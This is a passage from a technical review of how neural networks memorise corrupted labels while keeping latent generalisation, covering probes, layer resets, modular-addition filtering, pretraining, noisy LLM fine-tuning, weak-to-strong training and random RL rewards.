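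The new probe also beat logistic regression in most cases, although both are linear. Logistic regression minimises the loss on the corrupted labels, so fitting the wrong ones lowers its loss. In most networks, its accuracy on at least one or two layers fell along with the network's own accuracy as training continued. A probe with one direction per class has little capacity to fit individual exceptions, and it computes each direction from thousands of examples. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest a similar explanation but have not tested it.

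When MASC was used to relabel the training set of the fully connected CIFAR-10 network at 80% corruption, it corrected only 0.24% of the wrong labels. For the MNIST version, it corrected 7.75%. The same probes were much more accurate on new images than the networks were, so a probe can keep nearly all the wrong labels and still generalise better than the network. A likely reason is that each training image helped to define the subspace for its listed label and therefore lies almost inside it, whereas new images did not help to define any subspace.

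The probe can also memorise labels the network was never trained on. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained AlexNet on CIFAR-100 with true labels, then corrupted the labels and used them to build the probe, MASC, which reproduced a large share of the corrupted labels. A probe's fit to wrong labels is therefore not good evidence that the network stored them.

### What is there before training

If training builds the structure that a probe finds, the probe should do better on a trained network than on an untrained one. Before training, the networks' own outputs were at chance, but the MASC probe was already well above chance. At corruption rates above 20%, MASC on an untrained network was even more accurate than the fully trained network's own output.

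During training, latent generalisation in most networks rose with the network's own accuracy and peaked at about the same time. Afterwards, the network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers fell less and then levelled off. This fits the idea that early learning improves the hidden layers and that memorisation undoes only part of the improvement. Dropout made little difference to this pattern in most of the networks tested.

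In ResNet-18, however, MASC on two early layers of the untrained network beat the network's best early-stopped accuracy at high corruption rates. During training, MASC's accuracy stayed almost flat on one of these layers, which comes just before the first residual block, and rose only slightly on the other. Each layer has 16,384 outputs, more than five times the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the untrained network gives the probe a large set of random features.

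These were also the layers where MASC scored highest in ResNet-18, so most of the 43.9% accuracy at 80% corruption was probably available from the images and the random filters. Beating the network's best epoch is also less impressive because the network was trained without the usual regularisers. The ResNet-18 in the DivideMix paper reached 62.9% accuracy in its best epoch at the same corruption rate.

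Training did help in most of the other networks. When Ketha and Ramaswamy compared the best layers before and after training, MASC did better on the trained network at low corruption rates in every case. At 80% corruption, it did better on the untrained network for both fully connected networks and for AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset on which accuracy was close to zero anyway. The linear probe did better on the trained network in every case except AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption. Whether training helped on MNIST at 80% corruption therefore depends on the probe. Training did not improve what MASC could extract from the best layer, but it did make the classes easier to separate with one direction each.

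Building MASC from true labels raises its accuracy further. It reached 95.8% on the fully connected MNIST network trained at 80% corruption, and about 95% on the same architecture trained on completely random labels. Random labels contain no information about the digits, so the accuracy in the second case must come from the images, the architecture and the clean labels used to build MASC.

*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* compares hidden layers without fitting a classifier. Its measure finds each example's nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and ranks that neighbour by distance in layer $B$:

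$$\Delta(A\to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\times\,\text{average rank in } B \text{ of the nearest neighbour in } A,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. The value is near 0 if close neighbours in $A$ are also close in $B$, and near 1 if the two layers are unrelated. In very wide networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the last hidden layer was almost the same by this measure after training with moderate label noise as after training with clean labels.

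This similarity does not prove that the noisy networks learned good features, because a wide enough layer may preserve the relevant distances whatever happens in training. In wide MNIST networks with one hidden layer, features learned from clean labels also became nearly equivalent to random, untrained ones. Features learned from completely random labels were worse than untrained ones, both by this measure and when used to train a classifier on the true labels. Training on pure noise therefore does some damage to the hidden layer, even if the damage is small in very wide networks.

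### Writing the probe into the last layer

The linear probe can replace the network's final weights. A classifier's last step multiplies the last hidden layer's output by a matrix with one row per class. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced each row with the probe's direction $v_k$ for that class and set the biases to zero, so that the score for class $k$ became

$$z_k = v_k\cdot h.$$

The edited network then makes exactly the same predictions as the probe on that layer. This needs no clean labels and no further training.

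Late in training, the edit immediately raised test accuracy in most of the networks, often by a large amount. In several networks, accuracy on the corrupted training labels fell to roughly the share that were correct. The edit had therefore removed most of the memorisation, so the networks with higher test accuracy no longer fitted all their training labels. In ResNet-18 the edit usually failed, and at lower corruption rates it made the network worse. Its last hidden layer had no more latent generalisation than its output, and the method cannot transfer what a probe finds in earlier layers.

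Ketha and Ramaswamy edited the networks at epoch 40 and then trained them for 60 more epochs on the same corrupted labels. Test accuracy often fell again, though usually by less than it would have without the edit. The convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the gain from the edit at low and moderate corruption rates, but the fully connected CIFAR-10 network at 80% corruption ended up worse than the unedited network. Each result comes from a single run.

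In their earlier paper, they tried a less direct repair, retraining each network on labels that MASC predicted. For the convolutional MNIST network at 80% corruption, MASC corrected 72% of the wrong training labels, and retraining improved accuracy considerably. For the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, MASC corrected almost none of the wrong labels, and retraining improved accuracy only marginally. The method also needed clean data, and they used a fifth of the test set to choose the layer and decide when to stop.

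### Which layers memorise

The success of the edit suggests that in some networks much of the damage is in the final weights. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) examined all the layers of VGG-16, a deep convolutional network. They randomly permuted half of the labels in CIFAR-100, then trained the network until it had fitted more than 99% of the training set.

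Their main measure is manifold capacity. The hidden vectors of all images in a class form a cloud. Suppose each of $P$ clouds in $N$ dimensions gets one of two labels at random. Capacity is the largest ratio $P/N$ at which a flat boundary can usually separate the clouds with one label from those with the other. Compact, well-separated clouds have high capacity. With 50 images per class, clouds without useful structure have a capacity of about 0.04.

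Stephenson and colleagues grouped the mislabelled images in two ways, by their true classes and by their wrong labels. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the true-class groups became easier to separate with each deeper layer, although the network had never seen these images' true labels. The wrong-label groups stayed near the minimum separability of 0.04. By the end of training, this pattern had reversed in the last few layers, where the wrong-label groups were much easier to separate than before and the true-class groups were harder. The early layers had hardly changed.

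They then reset individual layers to their weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of its early-stopped peak, even though the three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights. The early layers' representations changed little. This may be because early layers detect edges and textures, which are as useful for fitting wrong labels as correct ones. Vanishing gradients do not explain it, because those layers still received substantial gradients until well after memorisation.

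*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found less evidence that the final layers play a special role. Resetting their weights to those from earlier epochs had little effect on how well a network classified its memorised examples. The paper concludes that memorisation is spread over several layers, that its location may depend on the model and the task, and that the layers involved are similar to those that matter for correctly labelled examples. The disagreement with Stephenson and colleagues may come partly from differences in what was measured. Their main result concerns accuracy on new images, which can recover when one layer changes even if other layers also help to store the wrong labels.

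For wide networks, the neighbour-based measure gives results that agree with those of Stephenson and colleagues. Label noise hardly affected the last hidden layer of a convolutional network with four hidden stages, but it weakened the link between that layer and the output scores. Neither study establishes whether this holds under heavy corruption, since VGG-16 was trained with about half of its labels wrong and the neighbour-based result holds for moderate noise. At 80% uniform noise, linear probes showed damage in all four blocks of a ResNet-18 (see the section on architecture).

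### A hidden rule in modular addition

With images, it is hard to tell structure that a network has learned from structure already in the inputs. Modular addition avoids this problem because an untrained network's features do not group pairs of numbers by their sum. Liu and Lu used this task to look for a general rule inside networks that had memorised wrong answers.

These networks also learned in a different order from image classifiers. They quickly fitted all their training labels, and test accuracy rose only much later in runs of 200,000 epochs, a pattern called grokking. Any hidden rule must therefore form while the network is fitting the wrong labels or afterwards, rather than being left over from early learning.

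With quadratic activations and clean labels, the solution has a known form. Each hidden neuron has one weight for every possible value of $a$, one for every value of $b$ and one for every possible answer $c$. In the ideal solution, all three sets of weights are cosine waves of the same frequency $\omega$:

$$u_a = \lambda\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega a}{P}+\varphi_a\Big),\quad v_b = \lambda\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega b}{P}+\varphi_b\Big),\quad w_c = \lambda\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega c}{P}+\varphi_c\Big),$$

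with $P = 113$ and $\varphi_a+\varphi_b=\varphi_c$. Squaring $u_a+v_b$ produces the product of two cosines, which contains a wave in $a+b$. Multiplying this by the output weight gives a term proportional to

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega(a+b-c)}{P}\Big),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The other terms can cancel between neurons with different phases. Adding up all 56 frequencies with equal weight gives the correct answer a score of 56 and every other answer a score of −0.5.

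Networks with ReLU activations have no known exact solution, but their weights also become periodic. Liu and Lu therefore filtered the trained weights, using a method they call frequency filtration. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and kept only that frequency in all three sets of weights.

Filtering restored near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. A network made from the discarded frequencies could still fit many of the wrong labels but contributed little to generalisation. So the memorising network had learned the rule, even though its output mostly didn't follow it.

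Keeping one frequency per neuron builds in knowledge of the task, but the phases suggest that the filter does not create the rule. Filtering an untrained network would also produce cosine waves, but their phases would be unrelated, so the useful terms would not reinforce each other. In the trained networks, the phases approximately satisfied $\varphi_a+\varphi_b=\varphi_c$, or the corresponding relation with a minus sign for modular subtraction. The fit became less exact as label noise increased.

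In another check, Liu and Lu kept the trained weights unchanged but replaced the ReLU with a quadratic function or with a mirrored ReLU, which passes on only negative inputs. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell. The rule still works after this change because its weights are symmetric, whereas the memorised wrong labels seem to depend on the exact shape of the activation function.

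Filtering also helped a transformer trained on modular addition with label noise. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer reduced its accuracy on the wrong training labels from 100% to 36.8%. Accuracy on the correct labels fell only to 98.1%, and test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

The 80% noise rate is less extreme than it sounds because the task has 113 possible answers. The correct answer kept 20% of the labels, while each wrong answer received about 0.7%. The correct answer was therefore about 28 times as common as any wrong one, compared with 3.5 times for ten classes at 80% corruption under the all-class convention. The result is strong evidence that memorisation can hide a learned rule, but weaker evidence about how little signal a network needs to learn one.

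### Rules and exceptions in the same neurons

A method that did not require knowledge of the frequencies would be more widely useful. Liu and Lu tried to split their networks into some neurons that carry the rule and others that store exceptions. They ranked the neurons by how periodic their output weights were or, without assuming periodicity, by strength:

$$\text{strength} = \max_c |w_c|\;\times\;\phi\big(\max_a|u_a| + \max_b|v_b|\big),$$

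where $\phi$ is the activation function. Strength estimates the largest effect that a neuron can have on the output. Liu and Lu then kept the top-ranked neurons, choosing the number that gave the highest accuracy on clean validation data.

Both rankings worked about equally well for addition and subtraction, but ranking by strength worked better for multiplication, where the useful weights are not periodic in the original numbers. Removing the other neurons improved test accuracy, especially at low noise rates, but much less than filtering the whole network did. Filtering after the split did not close the gap. With more noise, fewer neurons were strongly periodic, and the group that generalised best was smaller.

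In wide enough networks, the neurons selected for generalisation did not overlap with a smaller group that was enough to reproduce the wrong labels. But the limited gain from splitting suggests that most neurons carry some of the rule. Removing a neuron to get rid of its exceptions also removes its share of the rule, whereas filtering separates the two within each neuron.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that rules and exceptions were more closely connected in small transformers trained from scratch. One task was to add two four-digit numbers, and 5% of the 40,000 training sums had wrong answers. The transformers first learned to add correctly, even on those sums, and memorised the wrong answers later. After memorising them, the transformers still solved almost all new sums.

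Du and colleagues applied the network's final output step to its intermediate layers, focusing on the first digit of the answer. For sums with memorised wrong answers, the third of the four layers gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. In the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The network was still computing the correct answer for many of these sums before replacing it with the wrong one.

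Du and colleagues used a second task to test whether memorisation uses the reasoning steps. The transformer learned facts about fictional people and answered questions such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is. To answer by reasoning, it must first identify the mentor. Removing the information about the mentor from the hidden layers made the memorised wrong answers less likely, even though the transformer could have linked them directly to the words of the question. The effect was smaller than for new questions.

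Disabling important attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, also tended to harm the recall of memorised answers less than reasoning. Du and colleagues conclude that the network spreads the information it uses to recall a memorised answer across several words and intermediate results, so it can usually still recall the answer after losing one of them.

In the addition task, memorising a wrong answer changed the existing neurons only slightly. For example, the training set listed the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. Memorisation reduced its response to this sum from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its general pattern largely intact. When Du and colleagues replaced the neurons' responses with those from before memorisation, the network lost much of its ability to give the memorised answers,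 and its accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

Small adjustments of this kind explain how a network can store a few exceptions without losing the rule. But with 5% wrong answers, the network's output on new sums was already almost perfect, so little latent generalisation was left to recover. Du and colleagues tested noise rates only from 2% to 10% and expect generalisation to collapse at much higher ones. Their experiments do not show whether networks also reuse their reasoning steps to store wrong answers when most answers are wrong.

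## Pretraining as a prior against wrong labels

Most networks now start from pretrained weights, so their hidden layers contain useful features before training on the corrupted labels begins. This eases the main difficulty with averaging over noisy labels, which is identifying the images that belong together. A network trained from scratch has to learn these groupings partly from the corrupted labels, whereas a pretrained one may already group the images correctly.

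### Small changes for the pattern, larger ones for exceptions

Close to the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, a network's outputs change roughly in proportion to the change in its weights. Suppose that fitting a set of labels requires a change $r$ in the outputs on the training examples. If $r_i$ is the part of $r$ along the $i$-th direction of the Jacobian, and $\sigma_i$ is the singular value for that direction, the smallest sufficient change in the weights satisfies

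$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 \approx \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Changing the output by 1 along a direction with singular value $\sigma_i$ takes a weight change of $1/\sigma_i$, which is 0.1 when $\sigma_i = 10$ and 10 when $\sigma_i = 0.1$. If pretraining has given all dog images similar features, one small weight change raises the "dog" score for all of them, so the true classes lie along directions with large singular values. Labelling a single dog "ship" means separating it from very similar images, which usually takes a much larger change. Early stopping should then work well, as in the theorem for clustered data.

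Pretraining does not always make exceptions harder to fit, though. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a network's features distinguish individual training images. They trained a vision transformer from random weights on ImageNet with correct labels, and gave every image a second label drawn at random from 100,000 possibilities. An extra linear layer, the random-label head, learned to predict the second label from the transformer's final features. Its gradients did not reach the rest of the network, so the random labels could not influence the features.

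By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% by chance. The same kind of head failed on the untrained transformer, and a head attached after the first layer of the trained one scored close to 0%. Learning to classify images had therefore also produced features from which a linear layer can memorise arbitrary labels. A new output layer trained on corrupted labels for the same images could probably memorise many of them without any change to the features. But fine-tuning normally uses new images, which the features may distinguish less sharply.

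Becker and colleagues also used the head as a regulariser, training the transformer to make the head fail. With correct labels, this raised ImageNet test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but lowered the accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. They suggest that small datasets contain rare kinds of example that a network has to memorise. When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, the regulariser improved test accuracy substantially. It did not remove all the memorisation. Random labels became harder to predict from the last layer but easier to predict from layers 2 to 6.

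### Image networks with up to 80% wrong labels

*Pre-Train To Gain* (Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth, 2025) compares three starting points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: random weights, weights pretrained on ImageNet, and weights pretrained with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and trains the network to give the two versions similar features and different images dissimilar ones. Szczecina and colleagues ran SimCLR for 100 epochs on the CIFAR-10 training images.

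Each network then trained on the noisy labels for 10 epochs, about when overfitting begins on clean labels, so the results are closer to early-stopped accuracy than to accuracy after interpolation. The table gives clean test accuracy under the wrong-class convention.

| Wrong labels | Random weights | ImageNet weights | SimCLR weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
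| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Pretraining with SimCLR, which needs no labels, improves accuracy over starting from random weights by 5 points when the labels are clean and by 30 points when 80% of them are corrupted. Barlow Twins, another pretraining method that needs no labels, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 9.7% to 30.9% with 80% of the labels corrupted.

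Part of the 30-point gain probably comes from a weak baseline. The DivideMix paper's ResNet-18, trained from scratch with almost the same share of correct labels (90% corruption under the all-class convention), reached 42.7% at its best epoch, so 10 epochs were probably too few for the network with random weights. SimCLR's 57.2% is still more than 14 points higher, which is good evidence that pretraining helps even when most labels are wrong.

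The ImageNet weights gave only a small gain at 80%, and their accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Szczecina and colleagues blame the mismatch between the datasets. In a two-dimensional map of the features before fine-tuning, the SimCLR features formed clusters by class, but the ImageNet features showed no separation. That is surprising, because ImageNet includes many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. The ImageNet weights may have transferred poorly because the networks' first layer had been adapted to small images.

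Pretrained networks still needed early stopping. In a longer run of 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, the network that started from random weights peaked later and then lost accuracy quickly. The SimCLR network also overfitted, but it reached a higher peak and declined more slowly.

Frozen features lose less accuracy to label noise than fully fine-tuned ones, but they are less accurate with clean labels. Szczecina and colleagues tested a small vision transformer on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, using DINOv2 weights pretrained on a large external image collection. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 96.8% accuracy with clean labels and 92.9% with 40% wrong labels. A linear classifier on the frozen features gave 94.4% and 92.6%, so the advantage of full fine-tuning shrank from 2.3 points to 0.4. Frozen features might be more accurate with more noise, but these tests stopped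 at 40%. Training from scratch gave 90.0% and 83.2%. The best results, 97.6% and 96.2%, came from pretraining without labels on the satellite images themselves and then fine-tuning all the weights.

Pretraining helped less when the wrong labels came from human annotators. With about 40% of labels wrong, SimCLR added 6.0 points on CIFAR-10N and 3.7 on CIFAR-100N, which both use human labels. At the same rate of symmetric noise, it added 9.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 on CIFAR-100, although pretraining lasted 100 epochs instead of 50. As with convolutional features, grouping similar images helps little when the errors follow the same groups.

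### Language models with flipped labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained language models to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, after swapping the labels of some training examples. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
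| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-2 still classified most reviews correctly, while Qwen2 was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-2 did better with 30% flipped than with none, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning updated all of GPT-2's weights, whereas the other two models used a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to some layers. The paper cites Kim and colleagues (2024), who found that LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning with 20% to 60% label noise, and attributed this to the methods' limited capacity to memorise. But GPT-2 lost less accuracy than Qwen2, so a low-rank update doesn't guarantee robustness.

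With two classes, every wrong label for a given class is the same. In English-to-French translation, the wrong targets were unrelated sentences, so they had no such alternative in common. Replacing 40% of the translations lowered Llama-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, only from 52.0 to 50.4. But random wrong answers did much more damage in question answering, where Qwen2's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 68.0 to 49.7. The spread of the errors is therefore only part of the explanation.

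Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random errors with plausible ones. They fine-tuned a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, a pretrained text encoder, for tasks such as choosing which department should handle a support request. A language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples. With the original labels, accuracy was 86.9%. Symmetric noise lowered it by 3.4 points at 20% and 8.7 points at 40%. Changing 20% of labels to the option the classifier most often confused with the correct one lowered accuracy by 7.4 points.

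Plausible errors thus did more than twice as much damage as random ones at the same rate. Each figure comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri used the test examples to find the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference. Random errors also made the remaining correct labels much less useful. At 40% symmetric noise, about 1,700 labels were still correct, but the classifier scored 78.2%, which is between its scores with 281 clean examples (74.6%) and 564 clean examples (79.8%).

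*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes a similar contrast in earlier work on BERT, a pretrained text encoder. BERT withstood synthetic noise but lost substantial accuracy under realistic errors that depended on the input.

### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

A weaker model's mistakes also follow patterns in the input. In weak-to-strong training, a strong pretrained model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker one (the teacher). Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and found that students consistently outperformed their teachers. This result needs an explanation, because a capable student could in principle learn to reproduce all of the teacher's errors.

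In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the advantage to pretraining. In their model, an input $x$ has $d$ dimensions and its true label is $f(v_*\cdot x)$. The teacher outputs $f(v_{\text{weak}}\cdot x)$ and the student outputs $f(w\cdot x)$. The vectors $v_*$, $v_{\text{weak}}$ and $w$ all have length 1. If $w$ starts in a random direction, its overlap with $v_*$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$. For the difficult functions $f$ that the theory covers, a student with this starting point learns almost nothing from a number of examples proportional to $d$, even if every label is correct.

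Principal component analysis of unlabelled inputs stands in for pretraining, and the main direction it finds becomes the student's starting point. If this direction overlaps sufficiently with $v_*$, and the teacher's errors and the learning rate are small enough, the expected squared distance from the truth after $T$ steps is at most

$$a_T\,(2-2\tau) + (1-a_T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right), \qquad a_T = \Big(1-\frac{\delta\mu}{d}\Big)^T,$$

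apart from terms that vanish as $d$ grows. Here $\tau$ is the required overlap, $\delta/d$ the learning rate, $\mu$ the curvature of the loss near $v_*$ and $G$ the strength of the gradient noise. The teacher's errors enter through $\phi$, which limits how far they shift the average gradient. As training continues, the bound moves from its starting value towards the second bracket. Smaller steps reduce the first term in that bracket, but $2\phi^2/\mu^2$ remains however many examples the teacher labels. Symmetric noise has no such floor, because it averages out.

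The bound limits the student's distance from the truth but does not by itself prove that the student beats the teacher. In this model, the student matches all the teacher's labels when $w = v_{\text{weak}}$, so copying the teacher gives the lowest training loss, and the student can only do better than the teacher before it reaches that point. In simulations, students that started with an overlap of at least 0.7 quickly came closer to the truth than their teacher, but drifted slowly back towards the teacher's level over 2,000 steps. A student with an initial overlap of 0.1 never overtook the teacher.

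Yao and colleagues then tested, as students, 154 pretraining checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Teachers with about a billion parameters labelled which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. The students trained on these labels for one epoch to limit overfitting. The earliest checkpoints, including the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform the teacher. Later ones did, but their accuracy eventually levelled off and fluctuated.

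Students did better when a linear probe could predict the correct answers from their pretrained features. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the probe's accuracy explained about 90% of the variation between checkpoints. Part of this relationship follows from the design, because each student was also a linear classifier on frozen features. The experiment shows that pretraining supplies the features a student needs, but it does not test how full fine-tuning on a teacher's errors would change those features.

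One of the models in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) fits these results. In it, the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and gets the hard ones, which the teacher cannot represent, from its own broader pretraining.

Early stopping often helps students, though not in every setting. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with abundant data, a student stopped early can fit all the correctly labelled examples and generalise better than its teacher while its training loss is still large. In the paper's finite-sample setting, early stopping helps but is not strictly necessary. The paper also reports that Burns and colleagues saw gains from early stopping in some language tasks and when students learned to predict human preferences between chatbot responses, and that longer training could make students worse. *How to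 Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) instead discards examples on which the teacher has low confidence, which lowers the error rate of the remaining labels.

### Random rewards

Language models sometimes improve even when the feedback contains no information about correctness. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned the rewards at random, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a limit on the size of each update, reinforces habits that are already common after pretraining, such as reasoning in Python code, which was associated with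 more accurate answers in this model. Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping provides no useful learning signal by itself and that some Llama models also improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which contamination cannot fully explain. At the end of OLMo-2's main pretraining phase, random rewards added only 4.3 points on average, compared with 79.5 for correct ones. Shortly after a further phase on curated data began, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, but only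 four of eight runs improved greatly, and the average effect at later checkpoints was sometimes negative. The effect of random rewards therefore depends heavily on what a model learned before reinforcement learning, but how they produce gains is still disputed.
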